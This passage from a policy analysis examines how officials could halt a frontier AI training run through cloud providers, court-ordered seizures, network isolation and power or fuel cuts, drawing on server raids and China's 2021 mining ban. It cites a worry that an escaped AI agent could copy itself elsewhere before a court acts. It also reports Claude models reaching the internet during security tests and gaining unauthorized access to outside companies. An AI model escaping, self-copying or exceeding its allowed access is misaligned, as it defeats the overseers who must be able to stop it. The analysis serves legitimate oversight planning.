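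A provider that competes with its customer has the opposite incentive. SpaceXAI might gain if Anthropic had to halt its work at Colossus. It would probably obey an order readily, but Anthropic might suspect it of stopping more than the order required or of encouraging officials to issue it. Officials could reduce that suspicion by specifying which machines and accounts to suspend and having someone independent check what the provider did.

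Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to officials in June 2026, which shows that a financial stake doesn't always stop a provider from reporting a problem. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. An Amazon spokesperson wouldn't discuss this case but said governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

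Amazon sells cloud services to the government as well as to Anthropic, so it had competing interests. The episode is good evidence that a provider may report a danger at a company it has invested in, but weaker evidence that it would cut that company off, because Amazon left the shutdown to Anthropic.

### Work spread over several providers

Anthropic's computing comes from at least eight companies, including large cloud firms and specialist AI providers. Converge Digest also describes an arrangement in which private lenders finance the infrastructure. No single provider can see everything Anthropic runs. Amazon comes closest. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40% to 60% of Anthropic's total.

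If a run is within one cluster, officials need to act through only the provider that hosts it, at least at first. But the 100,000 accelerators in the example equal about 8% of the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, or 6% of OpenAI's. After losing one cluster, either company could resume the run at another provider by interrupting less important work there, as long as it could still access the checkpoint.

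Moving the run might not be easy. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and its engineers would probably need time to adapt a run designed for one type to another. Renting a new cluster could take even longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight market in which the hourly price of GPUs had risen by about 30%. But the five leading developers were using less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so others had plenty of suitable machines.

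Officials would have to freeze the checkpoints first or reach all the providers at about the same time, before the developer could copy its files from one provider to another. One provider, Nscale, is based in Britain, where a US order might have no direct force, so officials might need the British government's help.

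## Entering data centers, seizing servers and cutting network links

If neither the developer nor the cloud provider stops a run, officials can send officers to the site to have the machines switched off, sealed or removed. They can also have the site's external network links cut. Police have seized servers from data centers many times, but the largest case below involved about 1,100 servers, and a frontier cluster has more than ten times as many.

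### Getting lawful entry

In the United States, officers can enter a data center without the operator's consent under a warrant or a court order that US marshals enforce.

| Route | What officials must show a judge | How fast a judge can act | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Probable cause that the site holds evidence of a crime | The same day | Searching, and copying or removing evidence |
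| Seizure warrant | Probable cause that the law allows the government to confiscate the property | The same day | Taking the machines themselves |
| Restraining order or injunction | A likely violation of the law, and harm that can't wait for a trial | The same day for a restraining order, often weeks for an injunction | Whatever the judge orders, which could include halting a job |

Under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can issue a warrant by telephone. Officers then normally have 14 days to carry it out and must enter between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Gathering the evidence usually takes much longer than getting the judge's approval.

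A search warrant requires a suspected crime. Because the FRONTIER Act includes criminal penalties, evidence that a developer knowingly continued a run could justify one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would probably need an injunction to force entry.

A search warrant also gives officers limited help once they arrive. U.S. prosecutors explained in *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) that a warrant requires a hosting company to provide physical access, but the government has to find and collect the data itself. An injunction, by contrast, can order the operator's engineers to shut the machines down.

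Microsoft used the injunction route in 2011 against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) describes how the company obtained a court order and worked with the US Marshals Service to seize servers from five hosting companies in seven cities. According to SC Media, Microsoft and its partners investigated for a year before suing in February, and they seized the servers in March, so the court stage took only weeks. The case also shows that marshals can act at several sites in one operation, as they would need to if a training run were spread across the country.

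Officials can ask for a restraining order without warning the other side, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its case against the hosting company 3FN (*Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2009). Doing the same to stop a training run would deny the developer time to copy its weights elsewhere.

If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to shut down a system is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarizes their concern that this could be too slow, because an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials wait for a court order. A training run is harder to move.

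### Inside the building

A large data center typically has a fence, guards, a staffed entrance, and inner doors that open only with the right badge or fingerprint. If several customers share a building, locked cages may separate their machines. Officers with a warrant can get through quickly if the staff cooperate.

Entering a data center can take a large police operation when the operator is a suspect. In September 2019, German police raided CyberBunker, a former NATO bunker with iron doors and five underground floors, where a company rented servers to criminals. According to DW's *Darknet cybercrime servers hosted in NATO bunker* (2019), more than 600 personnel took part, including an elite federal police unit, and they had to break through digital as well as physical protections. They seized 200 servers and arrested 13 people. Officers would probably need far less force at a frontier data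 center, which is usually an ordinary commercial building whose owner has a lot to lose by resisting the police.

Handling the equipment may be harder than getting into the building. Recent Nvidia systems put 72 accelerators in one rack. At the 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator estimated earlier, each rack accounts for 108 to 144 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of 100 American homes. An officer who opened the wrong electrical panel could be electrocuted, and one who disconnected a pipe carrying liquid coolant to the chips could flood the equipment.

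Officers would depend on the operator's engineers, who know which switch controls each rack and how to drain the cooling system. They would also need someone who could identify the machines running the job, and if the developer rents the hardware, that person may work for the developer rather than the operator. If an engineer with access to the scheduler cancels the job while officers watch, nobody has to touch the hardware. Entering the data center may be most useful for bringing officers face to face with someone who can cancel the job.

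### Effects on other customers

In 2009 the FBI raided two Dallas data centers while investigating an alleged fraud against AT&T and Verizon. Data Center Knowledge reports that, according to the owners, agents took all the equipment at both sites. One site held machines for more than 300 customers and the other for about 50. An FBI spokesman said the machines were interconnected, so evidence about one company might be on another's equipment. The lead agent, Allyn Lynd, argued in an affidavit that a thorough search required a laboratory, because agents couldn't bring all the necessary manuals and specialized equipment to the site.

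The second site, Core IP, housed equipment for several telephone companies. *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reports that the raid affected the service that locates emergency callers in some areas. The FBI said it could take several days to restore the affected companies' servers.

One customer, Liquid Motors, managed inventories for car dealers and was not a target of the investigation. It had duplicate servers and a generator that could run for 30 days, but agents took all its servers and its backup tapes. *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (Zetter, 2009) reports that the company asked a federal court to order the return of its equipment. The judge refused after speaking privately with Lynd, who said others might have used the equipment for fraud. Even a cloud provider that had done nothing wrong might similarly struggle to get seized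 accelerators back quickly.

In 2011, the FBI raided a Virginia data center where the Swiss company DigitalOne kept servers. *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that, according to DigitalOne's chief executive, agents wanted one client's servers but also took dozens belonging to others. The websites of at least 120 companies were still down 35 hours later.

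A frontier cluster usually serves a single developer, so officers would be less likely to seize a third party's machines. The developer's own customers could still lose service.

### The dispute over Megaupload's servers

The Megaupload case shows what can happen to hardware after the officers leave. Megaupload, a file-sharing service that US prosecutors accused of large-scale copyright infringement, rented 1,103 servers in the United States and Canada from Carpathia Hosting. The servers held about 25 petabytes of data, five times as much as the 360 full checkpoints in the earlier example.

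On January 19, 2012, officers with a warrant searched a data center in Ashburn, Virginia, which held nearly 570 of the servers. They copied selected data and left the machines in place. Eight days later, prosecutors announced that the search was finished and that they no longer had custody of the servers.

Carpathia Hosting normally wiped a former customer's machines and rented them out again. But Megaupload wanted the data for its defense, film studios wanted it for possible lawsuits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted users to be able to recover their files. Carpathia said in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) that it was paying about $9,000 a day to keep the servers powered and connected. Moving them to its own building would cost another $65,000. It couldn't log in to the servers to sort the data, so it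 had to either keep everything or delete everything.

The government refused to take the servers and opposed giving them to Megaupload, partly because the defendants might move them overseas or use them to restart the business. More than three years later, the parties still had no agreement. QTS's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015) asked the court to let QTS, which had bought Carpathia, dispose of the machines. Storage by then cost $5,760 a month, and nobody had used the servers in any litigation since 2012.

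Other companies' copies fared worse. The hosting company LeaseWeb deleted the data on its Megaupload servers without warning, according to Softpedia's *Megaupload Blames U.S. Government for Data Massacre*. Another host, Cogent, later found that it couldn't read some of the drives it was storing. Data Center Knowledge's *Aging Hardware Could Corrupt Evidence in Megaupload Case* reports that parts inside the drives may have seized up.

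If a similar dispute left the example frontier cluster idle, it would cost the $4.8 million a day estimated earlier, more than 500 times what Carpathia was paying. To avoid this, officials would need to settle in advance who keeps the hardware, who pays for it, and when the owner can use it for something else.

### How much a frontier cluster weighs

The largest server seizure in recent years appears to have taken place in the Netherlands in May 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men accused of helping a hosting network get around European Union sanctions. Investigators believed Russia had used the network for cyberattacks. Customers received a message saying their data was lost.

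Most recent seizures are much smaller. In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from data centers in The Hague and Zoetermeer, which took thousands of virtual servers offline, according to a police statement on PrivacyWeb. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes another Dutch case in October 2026, and *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud* (Markovic, 2026) describes an operation reported the following month.

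At eight accelerators per server, the example cluster of 100,000 has 12,500 servers, about 16 times as many as investigators took in May. In the newer racks of 72, it fills

100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,400 racks.

Each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the racks together weigh a little over 1,900 tonnes. If a truck can carry 20 tonnes, removing them would take nearly 100 truckloads. If ten crews worked around the clock and each needed an hour to disconnect, drain and move one rack, the job would take almost six days. The government would then need somewhere to store the machines.

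Officers could seal the racks in place much faster than they could remove them. The operator's engineers would shut the racks down, and officers would lock the room, put tamper-evident seals on the cabinets and power switches, and post guards. Sealing suits a pause because the owner can restart the hardware soon after the order ends, but guards or inspectors would have to stay for as long as the pause lasts.

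Officers could also remove the switches that connect the racks, which are far fewer and lighter than the racks themselves. The accelerators can't train together without these switches, so a large run would stop until the developer found replacements. Removing some of the accelerators would achieve little, because the training software would recover as it does from any hardware failure.

Cutting network links wouldn't stop someone from using a finished model on a single rack. To prevent internal use as well, officers would have to keep the racks switched off.

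Officers would have the most reason to remove the storage. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would fit on a few drives, but large storage systems spread each file over many drives, so officers would need an engineer to find all the pieces or copy them. If the files are encrypted, seizing the drives still keeps the developer from using them, but officers can't examine the contents without the key. DW reports that German prosecutors expected to spend months or years processing the data from CyberBunker's 200 servers.

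### How network isolation works

Network isolation means cutting a data center's links to the outside while its machines stay on. Ramzanali told a Senate committee that AI data centers depend on fiber networks to move data in and out (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). The fiber cables usually enter a large building at two or more separate points, so that a single accident can't cut them all. Inside, they connect to routers, which direct traffic between the site and other networks.

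Outside the building, carriers move traffic between the data center and the rest of the internet, sometimes through exchanges where many networks connect. Each network announces to its neighbors which internet addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass these announcements, called routes, on to others. If every carrier withdraws its routes to a site, traffic from the public internet can't reach it, even though the cables are intact. Developers and cloud providers may also have private links between their own sites that don't use these routes.

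| Action | Who can do it | What may remain connected |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the fiber where it enters the building | Operator, or officers with its engineers | Cables missing from the plans, and wireless links |
| Switch off the site's routers | Operator, cloud provider or developer | Links that bypass those routers |
| Withdraw the routes | Carriers | Private links, and any carrier that didn't take part |
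| Cut the private links | Owners of the fiber | The ordinary internet connection |

Cutting all of a data center's network links prevents customers and remote employees from using a model there. It also prevents anyone from copying the weights out over the network, though someone could still carry them out on a drive. A training run that combines results across several sites halts too, unless the software lets each site continue alone.

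A training run within a single site can continue after its outside network links are cut, so officials can't rely on cutting them to stop it. The run might eventually fail if it needs an outside service, for example to replace a broken machine. Reinforcement learning would be more likely to fail if the model's tools depended on outside websites.

Cutting the network links also locks out engineers who work remotely, so someone with the right access has to end the run before the links go down or be at the site to end it afterward.

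### Why one missed path matters

Carriers can disconnect a customer very quickly when they want to. In 2008, two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, connected McColo, a hosting company whose servers controlled several large networks of hijacked computers, to the internet. Hurricane Electric didn't need a court order to disconnect McColo. It cut all its connections to the company within an hour after a Washington Post reporter contacted it, according to SiliconANGLE (2011).

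Compelling carriers to disconnect a site is harder, because of the problem that Colgan and colleagues identify in their fifth step: many private companies have to act, and one missed path can defeat the effort. If officials had a 95% chance of cutting each of ten independent paths, their chance of cutting all ten would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Leaving one connection in place can undermine an official measure against a network, as happened with the hosting network behind the Dutch arrests. The network belonged to Stark Industries Solutions, which had two main connections to the internet. In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned PQHosting, which provided one of them, but not MIRhosting, which provided the other. News of the sanctions had leaked nearly two weeks earlier, and during that time Stark's network assets moved to a new Dutch business that connected to the internet only through MIRhosting.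 MIRhosting's founder denied that the move was meant to evade sanctions. Investigators seized the servers a year later.

Disconnecting a site from the inside is easier than getting every carrier to cut its links, because all the site's fiber passes through a few entry points, where one operator can unplug the cables. In a shared building, the engineers would need accurate records to avoid disconnecting other tenants.

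Those records can be wrong. An article from the Office of Rep. Lieu describes three incidents in 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to outside companies. A vendor had given the test environment internet access it should not have had. Officers would therefore need to test whether traffic could still leave the building after engineers unplugged every cable on the plan.

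## Cutting electric power to a data center

A training run within one site can continue without outside network links, but not without electricity. A utility can disconnect a data center in seconds. However, most data centers have batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails, so the computers may keep running for days.

### From the transmission line to the rack

A large data center usually takes its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines. Transformers at a substation on or near the site lower the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of large breakers, then divides the supply among the buildings, and more transformers lower the voltage again. Before it reaches the racks, the electricity passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the computers running if the incoming supply fails.

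NERC's *Incident Review* describes three kinds of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A centralized UPS typically supports 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from a bank of batteries. A rack-mounted UPS works the same way but supplies only 3 or 4 kilowatts. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts. The batteries don't have to last long, because they mainly cover the gap until the site's backup generators are running.

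What happens when someone opens a breaker depends on which side of this equipment it is on.

| Where the power is cut | Who can do it | What happens to the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or utility substation | The company that owns the line, often on the grid operator's instruction | The UPS takes over at once, then the generators |
| The site's main switchgear | Data center operator | The same, unless the operator also keeps the generators off |
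| Generators | Data center operator | If the grid is also off, the computers stop when the batteries run down, usually within minutes |
| Breakers between the UPS and the racks | Data center operator | The computers stop immediately |
| An individual rack | Data center operator, or the cloud provider remotely | That rack stops immediately |

The utility controls only the first of these points, so it can't stop the computers at a site whose backup works. The operator can, but at a large site it has to open many breakers. The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 150 to 200 megawatts, so with centralized units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, it would have between 30 and 100 units.

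### Accidental tests in Virginia

Northern Virginia has an unusually high concentration of data centers. Three times since July 2024, many of them have switched to backup power at almost the same moment after a disturbance on the grid. In at least two of these cases, the disturbance was a fault on a single 230-kilovolt transmission line.

The first of these events began on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed. Automatic equipment shut off the line and tried several times to restore it, causing a new short circuit each time. In 82 seconds, the voltage in the area dropped six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, with each drop lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data center demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts.

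NERC found that these data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power and that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. At some sites, the controls count voltage drops and take the site off the grid after a set number, typically three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third drop and did not return for hours.

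A similar event on February 17, 2025 also involved about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other mid-Atlantic states. The event of July 22, 2026 was more than twice as large as either. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor pulled loose from its connector on a transmission line, apparently because improperly tightened bolts had made the connector overheat. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect about a minute later.

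*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) gave an early figure of 3 gigawatts, roughly the size of the first wave. According to PJM, total demand on its system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of about 3,800 megawatts.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that moved to backup power | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
| Highest grid frequency (normally 60 hertz) | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
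| Return to the grid | Most of it after several hours | Within 30 minutes |

The frequency rose because power plants were briefly producing more electricity than customers were using, and the surplus made their generators spin faster. In 2026, PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes by telling power plants to produce less. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 event caused serious damage, but PJM later said that the scale and speed of these sudden transfers had posed serious threats to the grid.

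The grid should be able to absorb a deliberate cut to one training site more easily than the disconnections of July 2026. The example cluster draws only about a twentieth as much power as the sites that disconnected then, and the grid operator would know in advance when the demand would drop. Cutting power to a campus of a gigawatt or more would need more preparation, because the resulting rise in voltage could push neighboring data centers onto backup power too. The utility would also have to prevent the site's generators from sending electricity back into the grid. Wharton reports that one data center fed power into the broken line in July 2026.

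Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in Virginia as evidence that backup power keeps data centers running when they lose the grid. The events are good evidence that many sites can switch to backup at once. They are weaker evidence of how sites would handle a cut lasting days, because these sites could have returned to the grid well before their fuel was likely to run out. The published accounts also don't distinguish sites that were training models from ordinary cloud data centers.

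### How long the fuel lasts

Large diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons of fuel for each megawatt-hour they produce. A site that draws 100 megawatts would therefore need

100 × 48 × 70 = 336,000 gallons

to run for 48 hours. The example cluster would need 504,000 to 672,000 gallons.

Two days of computing is less than 2% of the 116-day example run, but could be enough to finish a run that was nearly complete. Two days is also long enough to send a 14-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit link about 15 times, so officials would have to secure the checkpoints and limit outbound traffic before they cut the power.

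A site that takes fuel deliveries can run for longer. If a tanker truck carries 9,000 gallons, the example cluster needs 28 to 37 truckloads a day. Police could easily stop that many trucks at the gate. A power cut would therefore eventually stop a site that relied on diesel, if officials also blocked deliveries and had time to wait for the tanks to empty.

### Whether training sites have less backup

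All of this assumes that the generators can run the accelerators. A developer has some reason to save money by leaving the accelerators without backup power. An interrupted training run normally loses only the work since its last checkpoint, whereas a cloud provider's customers may lose sales as soon as their servers go down. Backup for the whole example cluster would also be expensive, since a 200-megawatt site would need at least 67 generators of 3 megawatts each.

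The developer could instead protect the storage, the network equipment and part of the cooling, and let the accelerators lose power. At a site like this, the utility could end the run in seconds, or in minutes if the accelerators had batteries. Officials wouldn't need to enter the building or find an engineer willing to help.

There is little evidence on how common such sites are. Epoch AI treats rows of backup generators as one sign that a building is an AI data center, so many AI sites must have some backup. But Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* says that a Stargate project in Abilene reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Backup systems evidently did not keep that site running, although the fault may have been in equipment that generators can't replace.

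Officials would have to check each site separately, starting with the air quality permits for its generators. A site that drew 200 megawatts could not continue a full-scale run on diesel if it had permits for only 20 megawatts of generators, but it probably could with permits for 250 megawatts.

### Sites that generate their own power

Some developers can't wait years for a grid connection, so they are building power plants at their data centers. According to a count by the research firm Cleanview, cited by Axios, 59 data centers with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts plan to generate some of their own electricity. Another firm, Occam Edge, tracks 12 projects, totaling about 10.6 gigawatts, where on-site generation is the main supply. The energy investor Jigar Shah expects that much of the planned off-grid capacity will never be built.

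A utility can't cut power to a site that doesn't use the grid, so officials would have to cut off its fuel, usually natural gas from a pipeline. The pipeline company or local gas supplier could close a valve, and the turbines would soon stop because large amounts of gas are hard to store on site.

If officials cut a data center's power, diesel generators may take over, as they would after a grid failure. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours, the site ran on diesel. The Abilene site uses both the grid and gas, so officials would have to cut off both and then deal with any backup generators.

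Governments have more influence over these plants before they open. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt Stargate campus, and the decision could contribute to a delay of years. Refusing a permit can prevent a cluster from starting, but it doesn't help stop one that is already running.

A site's power supply can also change quickly. Colossus 1 first ran off the grid on mobile gas turbines, which its owner installed within a few months, and later connected to the grid. Officials planning a power cut would need an up-to-date list of every power source the site could use. For a shutdown lasting months, they would also have to watch for deliveries of new turbines.

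### Power and cooling controls inside the site

Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually near an exit, so that firefighters can enter safely. It disconnects the computers from the UPS as well as from the grid, and they stop at once. Many rooms don't have one, and a button normally controls only one room, so shutting down a large campus might take people in several places. Pressing the button affects the training run in the same way as any other abrupt power cut.

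Switching off the cooling would also stop the accelerators, a little more slowly. Suppose a rack gives off 100 kilowatts of heat into a cooling loop that holds 100 kilograms of water. It takes about 4,200 joules to heat a kilogram of water by 1°C, so the water warms by

100,000 ÷ (100 × 4,200) ≈ 0.24°C a second,

or 30°C in about two minutes. The accelerators would slow down and then turn themselves off to prevent damage. If the pumps had stopped as well, the chips would overheat sooner, because the water around them would no longer carry the heat away.

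Letting the room overheat is a poor way to stop a run deliberately, because different parts of the room heat up at different rates and the heat might damage the drives that hold the checkpoints and other evidence. A site also needs backup power for its cooling as well as its computers. NERC notes that cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage disturbances, so a grid failure could stop the accelerators by overheating them even if every UPS worked.

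Anyone who can reach these controls is already inside the building or has the operator's cooperation, so an engineer could probably cancel the job in the scheduler instead. The power-off button is most useful when nobody at the site has access to the scheduler, or when the people with access refuse to cancel the job.

### Whether US officials could order a power cut

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly if an AI system escaped the control of the company using it. Heatmap News explains that electricity law doesn't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, particularly when the danger is to people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to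 stop it.

The paper covers sites that run finished models and excludes a catastrophe so severe that officials might disregard the law. A developer that refuses to end a training run is a simpler legal problem, because officials can take the company to court. But it would be just as uncertain whether they could order a utility to help.

The closest existing legal authority is probably section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders about the electricity supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events in which the Department of Energy used this authority between 2000 and October 1, 2026. Bad weather caused 23 of them.

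The Department of Energy can issue these orders on the day it receives an application. Its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) shows that PJM applied for one on January 26, 2026 and received it that day. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had received a same-day order two days earlier.

Both orders allowed the grid operator to make data centers run their backup generators, leaving more grid electricity for other customers. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) describes this as a novel approach that put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (Click2Houston, 2026). The Texas order exempted generators that served critical needs, including defense.

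The department used the same method again in warmer weather. For an order of June 30, PJM defined large users as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). The example cluster would easily qualify. Another order, dated October 12, authorizes PJM to call on backup generation as a last resort before declaring a grid emergency, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

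Under a May order, PJM could have transmission owners and local distribution companies carry out its instructions, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) reports that PJM could curtail power to data centers with backup generation before resorting to rolling blackouts. So the government already has a way to get data centers off the grid within a day, at least when electricity is short. Cutting power to stop a training run would involve many of the same people.

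However, these orders require the data centers to run their own generators so that they can keep operating. To stop a training run, officials would need those generators off.

The legal grounds are also different. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, the January order for PJM, the Secretary found an emergency because of a sudden increase in demand, shortages of electricity and generating plants, "and other causes". A government lawyer might argue that a dangerous AI system is one of those other causes. But section 202(c) is for requiring companies to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, so using it to deny electricity to one customer because of what that customer was computing would be a considerable stretch. The section therefore supports the paper's conclusion more than it undermines it.

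Federal officials also share authority over electricity with the states. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, rejected most of a PJM plan for large new users. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the plan would have curtailed users without matching new generation. FERC said this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. A federal order to disconnect a single data center could face both objections.

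Officials might still succeed. A utility might obey a legally doubtful order, as Anthropic did in June, and let the courts decide later whether it was valid. But because the utility would be cutting off a paying customer, it would probably want protection from a lawsuit first.

The FRONTIER Act might help, because the government could argue that a utility that kept supplying the site was knowingly helping the developer continue. The utility could answer that it was only providing the same service as before, and perhaps that state law required it to.

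If officials have to go to court anyway, they would do better to seek an order against the data center's operator than against the utility. A judge can act just as fast in either case, and the operator controls breakers that cut off power from the batteries and generators as well as from the grid.

### New grid rules for data centers

The Virginia events have led to new rules for large computing sites, but the rules are meant to keep those sites connected to the grid. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November 2026.

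PJM (2026) describes a proposal that would require computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to stay on the grid through brief changes in voltage and frequency. The rules would take effect on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. If the rules had applied in July, fewer data centers would have switched to backup power. They would not affect a deliberate cut, because a site can't stay connected to a line that has no power.

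NERC's standards could be more useful to officials planning a stop. Under the draft that Wharton described in August, owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 megawatts would have to register if the sites connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Grid planners would collect data on how each site responds when the voltage falls. Officials with access to these records would know which company to call about a site, and might learn whether it was likely to switch to backup power. The records wouldn't cover a run that a developer had split among 10-megawatt sites.

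PJM also plans to develop rules on how fast large sites can change their demand, which could affect how a pause ends. NERC warns that reconnecting a large load too quickly can disturb the grid, so a developer allowed to resume training might have to bring its cluster back in stages.

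## What cryptocurrency mining crackdowns show

Several governments have tried to shut down cryptocurrency mining, but none is known to have cut the power to a frontier training run. Like a training run, mining relies on specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can also measure how much mining stops.

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments in a public chain of blocks. To add a block, mining machines guess numbers until one machine solves a puzzle, and that machine's owner receives new bitcoins. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) defines the hash rate as the number of guesses per second. Bitcoin's software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a new block appears about every 10 minutes. If half the machines stop, blocks appear half as often until the next adjustment,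 so anyone can estimate the worldwide hash rate from the difficulty and the timing of blocks.

At a difficulty of *D*, miners need about *D* × 2³² guesses per block. In late July 2026 the difficulty was 126.23 trillion, which implies

126.23 × 10¹² × 2³² ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁰ guesses a second,

or about 900 exahashes a second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses). ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) gives a figure of about 868. That was roughly 12% below the peak in late 2025, because mining had become less profitable and some operators were turning their sites over to AI. The hash rate therefore shows how much mining has stopped, but not why.

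### China's ban in 2021

China's share of the world's hash rate fell from over 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Mining was therefore already shifting abroad when a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown in May 2021. The provinces then acted one after another. Inner Mongolia's ban took effect that month. Qinghai issued its order on June 8, and a prefecture in Xinjiang told the companies in one mining district to stop by 2 p.m. the next day, according to Forkast.News.

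Most miners belong to pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools experience sharp hash rate drop* (2021) reports that the main Chinese pools lost 11% to 30% of their hash rate within 24 hours around June 9. But one of them, BTC.top, told Forkast.News that it was concentrating its Chinese operations in Sichuan, where hydropower was cheap. About a week later, Sichuan ordered mines there to shut down too.

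Sichuan enforced its crackdown through the power companies. Early in June, the provincial energy bureau asked state-owned power companies how many mines they supplied. On Friday, June 18, it ordered them to cut off 26 named mines by Sunday, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) cites Chinese media reports that power to all the province's mines stopped at midnight that Sunday. Local governments also had to find any remaining mines, and Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) gives June 25 as the deadline for the inspections.

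Most of the 26 mines had registered with the government and paid extra to operate in approved industrial parks. The Block suggests they may have lost power first because they had registered. Mines that bought electricity directly from small hydropower plants were harder to find because the state grid did not supply them.

The world's hash rate fell to a low of 57.47 exahashes a second on June 27, nine days after the Sichuan order, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That was about 70% below its level before the ban, though a one-day figure can easily be off by 10% or more because blocks arrive at random. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) estimates that about 51% of mining was exposed to the ban, a figure closer to China's known share. On either estimate, half or more of the world's Bitcoin mining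 stopped within about two months.

The central government did not publish nationwide rules until September 24. They banned new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). By then, the global hash rate was already recovering.

### Recovery abroad

The hash rate was almost back to its earlier level by December 21, 177 days after the low, and it set a record of 248.11 exahashes in February 2022. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains why a ban in one country encourages mining in others. The network pays out the same total reward however many machines compete for it, so if half of them stop, each remaining machine earns twice as much on average. This gives miners elsewhere a reason to add machines if they can get them.

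When China cracked down on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, owners were able to move many of their machines abroad. Operators often keep mining machines in shipping containers, and *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border. Established miners in Kazakhstan received many calls from owners looking for somewhere to plug in their machines. The hash rate in the United States rose from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, though some of that growth came from new equipment.

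### Covert mining and how researchers measure it

Some miners never left China. The Cambridge Centre's data showed the country's hash rate at zero in July and August 2021, then at 30.47 exahashes in September, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The center thinks many Chinese miners had kept working while disguising their location, and became less careful once the first shock had passed.

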